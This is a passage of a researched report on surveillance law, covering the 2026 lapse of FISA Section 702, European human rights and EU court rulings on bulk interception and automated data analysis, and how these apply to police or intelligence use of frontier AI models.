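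The main reason for doubt was another secret ruling. On March 17 the surveillance court approved the program for another year, but Wyden (2026) told colleagues that its opinion described "serious abuses" that affected Americans' rights. According to news reports cited by the Brennan Center, the FBI had been using another filter tool, and the NSA and CIA had similar ones. CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* (2026) noted that the court had reportedly ordered the agencies to rebuild the tools and that the Justice Department had appealed. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wrote in March that there was "zero evidence of intentional abuse" since 2024 (Himes, 2026). Himes and Wyden could both be right, because a badly designed tool can violate many people's rights without anyone intending it.

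Voters could not judge for themselves because the order was still unpublished in early December. The American Prospect (2026) wrote that the government must publish such opinions within 180 days, which would have meant by mid-September.

In early June, a renewal of Section 702 with moderate reforms seemed possible. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for using his post to attack the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Even Democrats who supported the program refused to renew it under Pulte, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), and Section 702 expired on June 12.

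Surveillance continued regardless, because the law keeps existing court orders in force until they expire, in this case on March 17, 2027. After that the government will generally need an individual order for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. If such an order allowed wiretapping inside the United States without court approval, it would revive the constitutional dispute of 2001.

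After Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Himes and Senator Mark Warner were trying to renew the law before the new Congress met. Wyden wanted a warrant requirement first. By November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to put the renewal into the annual defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

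### Companies that complied and companies that resisted

All these programs depended on private companies, and most of the companies cooperated. Qwest, a telephone company in the western United States, did not. After September 11, the NSA asked it for customers' call records. Its chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, refused because the agency had no court order, according to his lawyer. Nacchio, later convicted of insider trading, claimed that the government had retaliated by withholding contracts, but no court established this. His refusal protected Qwest's customers but did not stop the program, because larger companies supplied their own customers' records.

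In 2007, the government ordered Yahoo to hand over foreign targets' communications under the Protect America Act. Yahoo argued in court that the demand violated the Fourth Amendment, but the surveillance court ordered it to comply in 2008. The government sought fines of $250,000 a day, and an appeals court upheld the ruling. Secrecy rules stopped Yahoo from telling its customers about the case for years.

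Yahoo's challenge to the Protect America Act is relevant again now that Section 702 has lapsed, because that Act also expired while Yahoo was fighting it. The surveillance court held that the existing orders still applied, according to a Congressional Research Service account that does not name Yahoo. Warner warned in June that companies would stop handing over data without Section 702's legal protection (The Washington Times, 2026). But Congress had also extended that protection for existing orders, and Goitein expected the court to compel any company that refused.

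Apple had more success in 2016. The FBI wanted to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. It obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would remove the phone's protection against repeated passcode guesses. Apple refused, arguing publicly that such software would endanger every iPhone owner. The government then opened the phone with another party's help and dropped the case, so no appeals court decided whether it could force Apple to write the software.

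Rozenshtein, who now wants Congress to set the rules for military AI, drew on such conflicts in *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018). The term means companies that stand between the government and the data it wants. They can resist by demanding proper legal process and suing, by designing products that are harder to search, or by mobilizing public opinion. He argues that they often strengthen democratic control, because lawsuits bring in judges and public campaigns bring in legislators, but that they weaken it when they use technology to block surveillance the law permits.

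An AI company supplying an intelligence agency is in a weaker position than Apple was. Apple held out partly because its customers wanted secure phones, whereas the AI company's customer is the agency itself. The people under surveillance may have no relationship with the company. Yahoo knew whose messages the government wanted and could argue for those people, but Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. Of Rozenshtein's three methods, Anthropic used appeals to public opinion most effectively.

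### Who found the abuses and how long the remedies lasted

| Practice | Who exposed it | Who stopped or restricted it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretapping for domestic security without a warrant | Defendants in a criminal case | Supreme Court, 1972 | *Keith* remains law |
| SHAMROCK | Senate investigators | Secretary of defense, 1975, then Congress, 1978 | Bush bypassed FISA after 23 years |
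| Warrantless wiretapping after 2001 | Journalists and their sources | Surveillance court, 2007 | Congress loosened the rules within three months of the stricter order |
| Bulk phone records | Edward Snowden | Congress, 2015 | The ban has lasted 11 years |
| Improper FBI searches | Justice Department auditors | Surveillance court and FBI, then Congress, 2024 | Auditors found the filter tool after four months |

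No company exposed any of these programs. Employees did more to reveal them. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, disclosed in 2006 that the NSA had equipment in a company building in San Francisco. A company's refusal lasted as long as the company wanted it to, but it did not bind anyone else.

The executive has the best record of finding routine violations, because its auditors can see systems that outsiders cannot. Yet the auditors were effective largely because they had to report to a court. Limits that depended on the executive alone were fragile. In 2020 Attorney General William Barr authorized an audit office in the FBI to check the bureau's compliance with surveillance law. By March 2025 the bureau planned to merge the office into another division and abolish its director's post, although the inspector general had found the office useful and understaffed.

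Congress produced the broadest remedies, but only after someone else revealed the problem or a scandal prompted it to investigate. In 2008 it legalized much of what it had previously forbidden. Its most useful practice was putting expiry dates on surveillance powers, but these help only if enough legislators know how agencies use a power before they vote on renewing it. When Congress renewed Section 215 in 2011, most members did not know about the secret ruling on phone records, and in April 2026 the House voted to renew Section 702 while the court's latest opinion was still classified.

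The courts produced both the longest-lasting limit and one of the worst interpretations. In *Keith*, the defendants' lawyers argued against the government in public. But the judges who first accepted that everyone's phone records were "relevant" heard only from the government, and the people affected did not know that the question had come up.

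## What the European Court of Human Rights requires of surveillance law

The European Court of Human Rights has spent almost fifty years working out what a surveillance law must contain, whereas American judges have mostly had to decide whether a particular kind of search needs a warrant. The court, which is separate from the EU's own court in Luxembourg, sits in Strasbourg and hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, including Britain, Turkey and every EU country. Its judgments bind any member state that buys a frontier model for its intelligence agencies, but they do not bind the Pentagon because the United States is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

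### The three tests in Article 8

Article 8 of the Convention protects private life, family life, the home and correspondence. A government that interferes with any of these must pass three tests:

1. The interference is "in accordance with the law".
2. It pursues an aim that the article lists, such as national security or the prevention of crime.
3. It is "necessary in a democratic society", which includes being proportionate to the aim.

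Governments rarely fail the second test, legitimate aim, in surveillance cases. In *National Security as Exception*, a critical study of the court's record, Duroy and Scheinin (2026) point out that the court's own registry describes judges as "invariably" accepting the fight against terrorism as a legitimate aim. On the third test, the court gives states a "margin of appreciation", meaning some freedom to choose how they protect national security. Much of the argument has therefore been about the first test.

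The requirement that surveillance be "in accordance with the law" at first meant that it needed some basis in domestic law. The Court now also applies a standard to the law's content, known as quality of law. The public must be able to read the law and foresee its effects, and the law must contain adequate safeguards against abuse. To make a secret power foreseeable, the law must make clear when officials may use it, on what conditions, and with how much discretion. Suspects need not be able to predict when the police will listen to them.

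### From *Klass* to *Zakharov*

In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers challenged a statute that allowed secret monitoring of mail and phone calls. They could not show that anyone had monitored them, but the court heard the case because otherwise the secrecy of the monitoring would have made the statute impossible to challenge. (The US Supreme Court dismissed *Clapper* for lack of such proof.) The European court warned that such a law could destroy democracy while claiming to defend it, and said supervision by a judge was desirable in principle. It still upheld the statute, which relied on a parliamentary board and an independent commission instead.

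Britain lost the next major case, *Malone v. United Kingdom* (1984). The police had tapped the phone of James Malone, an antique dealer accused of handling stolen goods, on a warrant from the home secretary. Officials followed a settled practice, but nobody could tell which parts of it were legal rules and which parts officials could change at will. The court found a violation on this ground alone, without considering whether the tapping was necessary. *Concurring Opinion of Judge Pettiti* argues for a more explicit decision that was not confined to this point. The court also held that giving the police a list of the numbers Malone had dialed interfered with his rights. Five years earlier, in *Smith v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court had found no search in similar circumstances.

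Later cases turned the demand for clear rules into a checklist, which the court applied to Germany in *Weber and Saravia* (2006). A law on interception had to specify:

- the offenses that can justify it
- the categories of people it can affect
- a time limit
- the procedure for examining, using and storing the data
- the precautions for sharing the data
- the circumstances in which officials must erase the data

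German intelligence was searching international communications for keywords. The court rejected the complaint because German law contained these minimum safeguards.

In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the court found Russia's surveillance law inadequate even though it required a judge's approval for wiretaps, an important safeguard. The law also made phone companies install equipment that gave the security services direct access to calls. Officers did not have to show the companies a court order, so they could listen without one. The court confirmed that the six safeguards also apply to national security cases, and it examined who supervised the surveillance, whether the people affected ever learned of it, and what remedies they had. An agency that runs a model on its own isolated servers presents a similar problem unless an outside inspector can read the logs.

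A month later, in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary*, a smaller panel required surveillance to be "strictly necessary". One of its judges, Pinto de Albuquerque, wrote a concurring opinion accusing his colleagues of deliberately departing from *Zakharov*. So it was unclear how strict the court would be about the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden had revealed in 2013.

### The 2021 judgments on bulk interception

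Bulk interception means collecting communications in quantity first and selecting from them afterwards. On May 25, 2021, the Grand Chamber, the court's highest formation, ruled on the British and Swedish versions. It held in the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) that the Convention does not forbid the practice, but that states need strong safeguards to operate it. The judgment divides the process into four stages:

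1. The agency intercepts communications and keeps them briefly, together with data about who sent what to whom.
2. Computers search this material with "selectors", such as an email address, or with more complex queries.
3. Analysts examine what the search has selected.
4. The agency keeps the results, uses them in reports and may share them.

The court held that Article 8 applies at every stage of surveillance and that the intrusion grows from one stage to the next. It rejected the British government's argument that privacy is not meaningfully affected until the agency selects a person's messages for examination. The ruling is also hard to reconcile with American officials' argument that searching messages the government already holds needs no separate justification.

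The four stages are based on the assumption that computers search the material and people read it. A frontier model can do both, and could write a profile of someone before any analyst looks at the material. The judgment provides a basis for dealing with this because it requires the strongest safeguards where "information about a particular person will be analysed" or an analyst examines the content. On a natural reading, the first condition covers analysis by a machine, though the court has yet to apply it to a language model.

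The court called its solution "end-to-end safeguards". A body independent of the executive, though not necessarily a court, must authorize the operation at the outset, knowing its purpose and which communication routes the agency is likely to tap. Agencies persuaded the judges that they cannot list every selector in advance, but the authorization must at least identify the types of selector. If a selector points to an identifiable person, someone in the agency must check the justification before an analyst uses it. An independent authority must supervise every stage. Anyone who suspects interception must be able to complain to an independent body whose decisions are binding.

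The court then listed eight matters that domestic law must clearly define. Britain and Sweden failed on different ones:

| What the law must define | Britain | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for bulk interception | Broad, but acceptable with other safeguards | Accepted |
| When an individual's communications may be intercepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Procedure for authorization | Failed: a minister approved warrants without knowing the types of selector | Accepted |
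| Procedures for selecting, examining and using material | Failed: no prior check on selectors for named people, and vague limits on what analysts could read | Accepted |
| Precautions when sharing material | Accepted | Failed: no duty to consider privacy before sending material abroad |
| Limits on duration and storage, and rules on deletion | Accepted | Failed: no clear rule on destroying material without personal data |
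| Independent supervision | Accepted | Accepted |
| Independent review afterwards | Accepted | Failed |

The European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's strong oversight of surveillance could not make up for the lack of independent authorization at the start. The court praised two institutions. The Interception of Communications Commissioner, a former senior judge, inspected 970 warrants in 2016. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal took complaints from anyone who suspected they were under surveillance, and it could cancel warrants and order agencies to destroy records. The finding matters for arguments about AI because officials often offer audits and reports in place of prior approval.

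In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights criticized the "dual role" of the Swedish inspectorate, which handled complaints but also had supervisory duties, so it could end up reviewing its own work. The inspectorate also gave complainants no reasoned decisions.

The judges required the same protection for communications data as for content. They wrote that records of contacts, locations and browsing can "paint an intimate picture of a person" when an agency analyzes them in bulk. Amodei made much the same argument about purchased records. But the judgment did not deal with data that agencies buy, and the court would have to extend its reasoning to cover such data.

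The court voted 12 to 5 to accept Britain's rules for requesting intercepted material from countries such as the United States, although ministers rather than an independent body approved the requests. In the *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judges Lemmens, Vehabović, Ranzoni and Bošnjak* (2021), four of the dissenters saw no reason to drop independent authorization just because another country had done the intercepting. The majority had relied partly on a British rule against using such requests to get around the law. The four judges replied that this rule is not itself a safeguard against misuse, because somebody has to make sure that officials follow it.

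### Judgments since 2021

The court has since extended these principles to people abroad, to direct access by the police, and to facial recognition. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023), it held that people living outside Britain could complain about interception by British agencies, because the intrusion happens where the agency intercepts and searches the messages. The ruling protects some of the people whom Anthropic's ban on "mass surveillance of Americans" left out.

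*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) is the Court's first judgment on facial recognition. Nikolay Glukhin had traveled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The police identified him from images online, apparently used live facial recognition to find him days later, and charged him with a minor offense. The judges called the technology highly intrusive and found no pressing need to use it against a peaceful demonstrator. They expressly did not decide whether facial recognition can be justified in general.

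Two cases from 2024 concern access that bypasses the companies holding the data. Polish law let the police and intelligence services search everyone's retained phone and internet records directly, without the providers' knowledge. In *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska v. Poland*, the court held that later review by judges was not a sufficient safeguard for such sweeping retention and access. *Podchasov v. Russia* concerned a law that required the messaging service Telegram to store all its users' messages and help the authorities decrypt them. Telegram could not weaken the encryption for one suspect without weakening it for everyone, so the court found the duty to help decrypt messages disproportionate. It added that general access to the content of messages without sufficient safeguards impairs the "very essence" of the right to private life.

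*Škoberne v. Slovenia* (2024) may be the most important case for the analysis of stored data. Slovenian companies had to keep everyone's call and location records for 14 months, and investigators obtained one defendant's records with court orders. *Mass surveillance* (2025), a case-law guide by the European Court of Human Rights and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, reports that the judges found the orders insufficient. If the law under which companies keep the data violates Article 8, so do the authorities' access to the data and later processing of it. An agency therefore could not defend an AI search of such data solely on the ground that a judge had approved it.

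Reusing data for a new purpose can still be lawful. In 2025 the Grand Chamber accepted that Dutch prosecutors could pass phone-tap material to the competition authority, according to ACA-Europe (2025), an association of administrative courts. In February 2026 the court ruled unanimously against a Bulgarian law that lets the secret services plant undercover agents in organizations and professions. Vassileva (2026) explains in *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria* that the law offered no effective guarantee against arbitrary use. Because that case did not involve interception, the demand for safeguards would presumably also apply to other secret methods, including analysis by an AI model.

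### Company policies and secret directives

Suppose a European intelligence agency wants to run a frontier model over a whole city's location records, and its only limits are the supplier's usage policy. The policy would not satisfy the first part of Article 8. It is a term of a contract between the supplier and the agency, so it gives the agency no legal power over anyone else. Even if the policy forbids some uses, it does not give the agency legal authority for the others.

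People in the city also could not foresee how the policy would affect them. The supplier may have agreed to looser terms in private, as Anthropic reserves the right to do for some government customers, and the parties can change those terms whenever they like. The policy does not provide for independent authorization or a body to hear complaints. A supplier that runs its own filters, as OpenAI does, could stop some abuses, and this might count in the agency's favor because the court considers how a system works in practice. The state would still need a law to meet the court's other requirements.

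An executive directive comes closer to meeting the requirement because it is at least an act of the state, but if nobody outside the government can read it, it fails for much the same reason as the practice in *Malone*. Britain lost again in *Liberty v. United Kingdom* (2008), largely because it had kept secret its rules for selecting, sharing and destroying intercepted material. In 2022 Bulgaria lost a case partly because it had no public rules on how officials store and use communications data.

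In *Big Brother Watch*, the judges counted a government code of practice as part of the accessible law because it was public, both houses of Parliament had approved it, and officials and courts had to take it into account. An executive can therefore write much of the detail if a statute supports it. It can also keep some operational rules secret if the public rules show how far its discretion extends and an independent body can inspect the secret ones.

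President Trump's June memorandum would do badly by this standard. It bans unlawful surveillance, but the four dissenting judges said that rules of this kind cannot enforce themselves, and a classified annex cannot make the law foreseeable to the public.

Section 702, now lapsed, would have met some of the Court's requirements and failed others. An independent court approved its procedures every year, a safeguard British law had lacked, but the FBI's filter tool was not subject to any prior check, and *Clapper* left most people without a remedy. The secret ruling on phone records would have failed more clearly, because nobody could have foreseen it from the text of the statute.

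### Whether procedure is enough

In its 2021 judgments, the court condemned two surveillance systems and explained how governments could make such systems lawful. Watt (2021), in *Much Ado About Mass Surveillance*, noted that the court had condoned mass surveillance as a useful tool while adding new procedural protections. Pinto de Albuquerque, who had objected to the Hungarian judgment as a member of the panel, wrote that the court had "opened the gates for an electronic 'Big Brother' in Europe". According to The Independent's *Judge warns of electronic ‘Big Brother’ across Europe*, he said only seven European states practiced untargeted bulk interception and that the British government's case amounted to "trust us".

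The *Partly Concurring and Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judge Pinto de Albuquerque* calls the majority's language vague, its method biased and its safeguards defective. He wanted a judge to authorize interception, and he considered an agency's internal checks insufficient for selectors aimed at particular people. The British government had said that individual approval was impractical because analysts might run many thousands of searches a week, but he answered that intrusion on a large scale needs safeguards on the same scale.

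Duroy and Scheinin make the broader criticism that the court now checks whether a law contains the right procedures and no longer weighs the benefits of surveillance against its harms. The court called bulk interception "valuable" without public evidence of its results. In 2015 a British government reviewer described six successes, but Duroy and Scheinin think that at least four, and possibly all six, began with an existing suspicion. Terrorists are so rare that a search for unknown ones will mostly produce false leads. This is a serious objection to using bulk interception to find unknown terrorists. It applies less to detecting cyberattacks, which the court also had in mind, because they can leave recognizable technical traces.

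They also suspect a double standard, since the court has found the "very essence" of privacy impaired in Russia but has never used those words about Britain or Sweden. Differences in safeguards explain some of this. Russian officers could bypass the courts through equipment installed for them, while British inspectors could examine the agencies' records. But those differences don't explain why the court demanded examples of effective supervision from Hungary and accepted the value of British interception largely on the government's word.

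Defenders of the procedural approach reply that judges in Strasbourg cannot see the secret evidence they would need to weigh the benefits of surveillance themselves. A government that intervened in the Swedish case argued that the judges should therefore assess whether the procedural safeguards are sufficient as a whole. The court still requires domestic bodies with access to the secrets to assess necessity and proportionality at each stage. Even Centrum för rättvisa, the organization that won the Swedish case, said that surveillance plays "a vital role in keeping us safe" and called for robust safeguards rather than a ban.

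This reply is convincing only if the domestic bodies sometimes refuse requests, which the American surveillance court rarely did in its early decades. A country could set up a similar body, meet all eight criteria on paper and still restrain surveillance very little. The European Court can look at how a system operates in practice, so it could ask governments how often their authorizing bodies reject or narrow requests. That would address much of the criticism without requiring the judges to see secret material.

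### What governments did after losing

The judgments are binding, but the court cannot repeal a law. A committee of the member states' governments supervises what each state does to comply, and the results vary widely.

Britain has repeatedly changed its law. Parliament passed a statute on interception the year after *Malone*. By the time of *Big Brother Watch*, the government had replaced the rules in dispute with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 (Voorhoof, 2021). Under that act, a judicial commissioner must approve a minister's decision to issue a bulk warrant, which addresses the most important failing the court identified. The act came five years before the judgment, but the long series of earlier cases probably contributed to it.

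Russia did not fix the system that the court condemned in *Zakharov*, and nine years later the court repeated its findings about the same legal regime in *Podchasov*. The Council of Europe had expelled Russia in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine, so Russia was unlikely to comply. Bulgaria is still a member, but the court found its surveillance laws inadequate in 2007 and again in 2022, before the ruling on undercover agents in 2026.

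Governments can also respond to the demand for a legal basis by legalizing what they already do. According to Duroy and Scheinin, French cities such as Toulouse had for years used software to analyze video from public cameras without a legal basis. In 2023 France authorized the practice in a law for the Paris Olympics. The law at least let opponents read the rules and challenge them. France's Constitutional Council has since struck down, on procedural grounds, an attempt to extend the software to public transport.

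Hungary went further in March 2025, when its parliament allowed the police to use facial recognition in proceedings for every kind of infraction. The law provides the legal basis that Article 8 requires, but using the technology against peaceful protesters for petty offenses would be very hard to reconcile with *Glukhin*.

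## European court rulings on automated data analysis

Police and intelligence agencies could use frontier models to analyze the large amounts of data they have already lawfully collected. Two European courts treat automated analysis as an intrusion in its own right, and both have ruled on software that learns. The first is the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in Luxembourg, the final authority on EU law, including the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The second is the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe, which interprets Germany's constitution, the Basic Law. American government lawyers, by contrast, have argued that searching data the government already holds needs no separate justification.

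### Phone records and the French algorithms

The CJEU's cases began with data storage. A 2006 EU directive made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications, though not their content, for six months to two years. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the court declared the directive invalid. The directive covered people with no link to any crime, and it did not require a court or independent body to approve access to the records.

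*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) concerned a 2015 French law that let the intelligence services make telecom companies run algorithms over their customers' traffic and location data to look for signs of terrorism. The software was not supposed to identify anyone until it found something suspicious. The CJEU nevertheless held that the analysis interfered with fundamental rights "regardless of how that data is used subsequently", and that the interference was particularly serious.

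The court did not forbid the practice, but it set conditions:

- The state must face a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable.
- The analysis may last only as long as strictly necessary.
- A court or independent body must be able to review the decision to start it, and the result must bind the government.
- The software's criteria must be specific and reliable, and they may not rest on sensitive data such as religion or health alone.
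- A person must recheck every match before officials act against anyone.

The court called the third condition "essential", as a German Bundestag legal assessment (2021) points out. The first condition is stricter than anything the European Court of Human Rights requires for bulk interception, but a government that faces terrorism for decades could presumably keep renewing its program.

### Air passengers and self-learning systems

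A 2016 directive requires airlines to send their booking records to a special unit in each EU country. The records include itineraries, contact details, and payment and baggage information. Software compares them with databases and with "pre-determined criteria", which are abstract profiles drawn from past investigations. The profiles are meant to help find offenders the police do not yet know about.

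A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's version of this system. In June 2022 the CJEU (2022) described the surveillance as "continuous, untargeted and systematic" but upheld the directive by reading it narrowly. The units may compare passengers only with databases of people and objects that the authorities are looking for, because a looser reading would have allowed "data mining" in the files of intelligence agencies. Profiles must take account of facts that point to innocence as well as guilt, and they must not discriminate, even indirectly. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), a country may apply the system to flights within the EU only if it faces a real terrorist threat.

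The judges also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight given to them, without human intervention or review, because such criteria are not "pre-determined". They added that nobody may be able to work out why such a system flagged a particular passenger. The official reviewing the match could not then check the reason for it, and the passenger could not challenge the match in court.

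It is unclear whether the ban covers frontier models. The legal scholars Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula call its exact scope debatable in *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A model like the one Anthropic supplied to the Pentagon does not change after deployment, so a government could argue that it does not teach itself. But nobody has written down the criteria by which such a model would judge a passenger, and its reasoning is at least as hard to inspect as that of the systems the court had in mind, so the court's second reason applies in full. An official could more safely use a model to suggest criteria, which a person would then review and finalize in advance.

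The court also strengthened the right to a remedy. A passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to sue. If the passenger sues, the judge must see the criteria and the evidence, and so must the passenger unless state security is at risk. Thönnes and Vavoula infer that authorities would have to notify people after a confirmed match. When they wrote, neither the directive nor most of the national laws expressly required this.

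### Why most matches are false

In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers ruled out at least five of every six people whom the passenger software had flagged. The CJEU considered this "fairly substantial" but did not strike the system down over it, because the system had identified some dangerous passengers and people were checking the results. The figure combines matches against databases with matches against profiles, so it does not show how often the profiles alone were wrong. The rest of the people flagged were still of interest after review, but were not necessarily criminals.

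Even a very accurate tool will produce mostly false matches when used to search for something rare. Suppose a population of 100 million contains 1,000 real suspects, and a tool catches 99 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 990 suspects and about a million innocent people. The second column below shows the results of using the same tool on 10,000 people whom the police have already connected to a case, assuming 500 are real suspects.

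| | Whole population | People already connected to a case |
|---|---|---|
| People searched | 100,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Real suspects | 1,000 | 500 |
| Suspects flagged | 990 | 495 |
| Innocent people flagged | 999,990 | 95 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a suspect | About 0.1% | About 84% |

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, attributes the usual misreading of accuracy figures to the base rate fallacy. People hear that a tool is 99 percent accurate and conclude that anyone it flags is almost certainly guilty, forgetting how few of the people it checks are guilty.

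Human review is a limited safeguard. If analysts spent ten minutes on each person flagged in the first column, the work would occupy about 100 of them for a year, and nearly everyone they examined would be innocent. Thönnes and Vavoula warn that reviewers tend to trust a computer's recommendations and may accept matches more readily when these fit their own prejudices. A better model would make fewer errors, but the rate of false matches would have to fall a thousandfold, to about one in 100,000, before even half the people flagged were real suspects.

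Defenders of screening can reply that a false match does little harm if an official discards it in minutes, whereas a missed attacker may kill many people. That is a reasonable argument for a second look at a passenger's booking, but it is much weaker if a match leads to a search of someone's home, or if the innocent people flagged come mostly from one minority. Thönnes and Vavoula complain that the CJEU never explained how many false matches would be too many, although the problem came up at the hearing. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* objects that the ruling accepts the premise that "everyone is a suspect until proven otherwise".

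### The German judgment of 2023

German courts approach automated analysis through the doctrine that parliament itself must settle "essential" matters, above all those that seriously affect fundamental rights, and may not leave them to ministers or agencies. In *Kalkar* (1978), a case about a nuclear reactor, the Constitutional Court held that only parliament could decide for or against nuclear power, but it let the executive apply safety standards that change as science advances. This division is a good answer to the complaint that AI develops too quickly for legislation.

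The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) applied the doctrine to police software. Hesse had bought the Gotham system from Palantir in 2017, and a year later its parliament passed a law authorizing it. The software linked previously separate police databases and could also draw on data from seized phones and records of which phones had been near a particular cell tower. About 2,100 people had access, and they used it in around 14,000 cases a year, 12,000 of them as a precaution against future crimes. Hesse had a serious reason for wanting the software, because poor exchange of information between police systems had become obvious during the investigation of murders by the NSU, a neo-Nazi group. Hamburg had passed a similar law but never used it.

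German law already restricted the reuse of data for new purposes. The judges explained that this principle dated from a time when people linked most records by hand, and the time this took limited what the police could learn. Authorities use automated analysis to overcome that limit. It can produce profiles of someone's movements, behavior and relationships that no officer could have assembled by hand. The judges therefore concluded that it may need a justification beyond the one for collecting the data.

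How strong the justification must be depends on the data and the methods. An analysis is more intrusive if it includes witnesses and victims, or records from social networks. Looking up a known name is fairly mild. Searching for unusual patterns without a particular suspect is more serious, and using software to rate how dangerous a person is would be more serious still. The court also worried that private or foreign suppliers might secretly manipulate the data or gain access to it. The Pentagon later voiced a similar fear about Anthropic, though the German court's concern was for the people in the database.

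The judgment links the severity of the analysis to what the police must show before they start:

| Severity of the analysis | Minimum justification |
|---|---|
| Serious, such as detailed profiles of movements or relationships | An identifiable danger to life, liberty, the security of the state or something of similar weight |
| Less serious, because the law limits the data and methods | Either an identifiable danger to a considerable interest, or the protection of a particularly weighty one |
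| No more revealing than slow work by hand | Compliance with the rules on reuse, with at least some grounds for the search |

An identifiable danger requires specific facts about what might happen, roughly when, and who is involved. General police experience is not enough. This threshold also makes the software more useful, because a search that begins with grounds for suspicion is closer to the second column of the base-rate example than the first.

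A legislature can thus give the police powerful tools with a high threshold for using them, or modest tools with a lower one. If it chooses modest tools, it must write the basic limits on data and methods into the statute and expressly exclude self-learning systems. The police can fill in technical details, but they must document and publish the criteria. The court insisted on publication because people seldom find out that the police have analyzed their data, so they seldom sue, and judges get few chances to correct how the police interpret the law. The same problem arose in the American case *Clapper*, which failed because the plaintiffs could not prove they had been surveilled, but that ruling did not require publication.

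A frontier model that can answer any question about a merged police database would almost certainly fall into the most serious category. The court did not ban such models outright, but it held that the police may use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards, which it did not have to specify.

The Hesse and Hamburg laws set almost no limits on data or methods, yet allowed precautionary analysis before any identifiable danger existed. The court struck down Hamburg's precautionary power immediately. It let Hesse keep its own until September 30, 2023 at the latest, on strict conditions that included a written explanation in every case. Both states kept the power to analyze data to avert a danger, because the complaints against that part of the laws were inadmissible.

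### New laws and new complaints

On the day of the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, announced that he would seek a statutory basis for VeRA, the state's own analysis system (Euro Security (2023)). *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle (2026)) describes the wave of federal and state legislation that followed. It counts nearly three dozen earlier decisions on the information powers of security agencies in which the Constitutional Court had also demanded corrections without rejecting the power itself.

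Complaints against two of the new laws were pending in September 2026. One concerns Hesse's revised law, which is back before the Constitutional Court. In March the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, sent the judges a statement on it. *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026) discusses vague rules on methods, the difficulty of auditing the software and avoidable dependence on suppliers. The other complaint, filed against Bavaria's law by the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a civil liberties group, relies partly on the doctrine of essential matters.

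Several legal scholars think the legislatures have done the minimum or less. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, do not understand why lawmakers make so little use of the options the court gave them, especially the choice of which databases to include. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, objects that the police merge data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool before anyone runs an analysis. He considers the laws unconstitutional because they set no time limits on keeping this pool. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, finds that bills to give similar powers to the federal criminal police and the Federal Police leave open how to prevent discrimination, keep people in control and provide a remedy.

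These writers are critics, and a police chief with terabytes of seized phone data to search would emphasize other points. Still, an expert statement to Berlin's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus, identifies a real weakness in relying on courts. According to the statement, legislators increasingly leave the development of security law to the Constitutional Court and then copy the court's limits into their statutes. Legislatures can easily end up offering no more protection than the constitution requires. Parliaments may also lack the knowledge to do better. Nicklas (2026) argues in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht* that they cannot hold the executive to account for software they do not understand.

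### The exceptions for national security

These rulings protect people better from the police than from intelligence agencies. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state. In 2020 the CJEU ruled that governments cannot escape EU law simply by invoking national security, but it relied on the fact that France had ordered private telecom companies to process their customers' data. If an agency intercepts messages itself and analyzes them on its own servers, it generally has to follow only national law and the European Convention on Human Rights. An intelligence agency running a frontier model on a classified network would usually be in that position. If it bought the data from a broker, EU law would bind the broker but probably not the agency.

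The EU's AI Act similarly distinguishes national security from ordinary law enforcement. According to *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* (Pfeffer, 2026), police analysis tools usually count as high-risk AI, for which the act requires record-keeping and human oversight, among other things. The act exempts national security uses, so these requirements don't apply to an intelligence service or to any private contractor that runs the tool for it. If the police later use the tool for ordinary law enforcement, the act applies again.

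The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on the subject. Countries that join do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, though those activities must still respect international human rights law. The treaty does not cover national defense.

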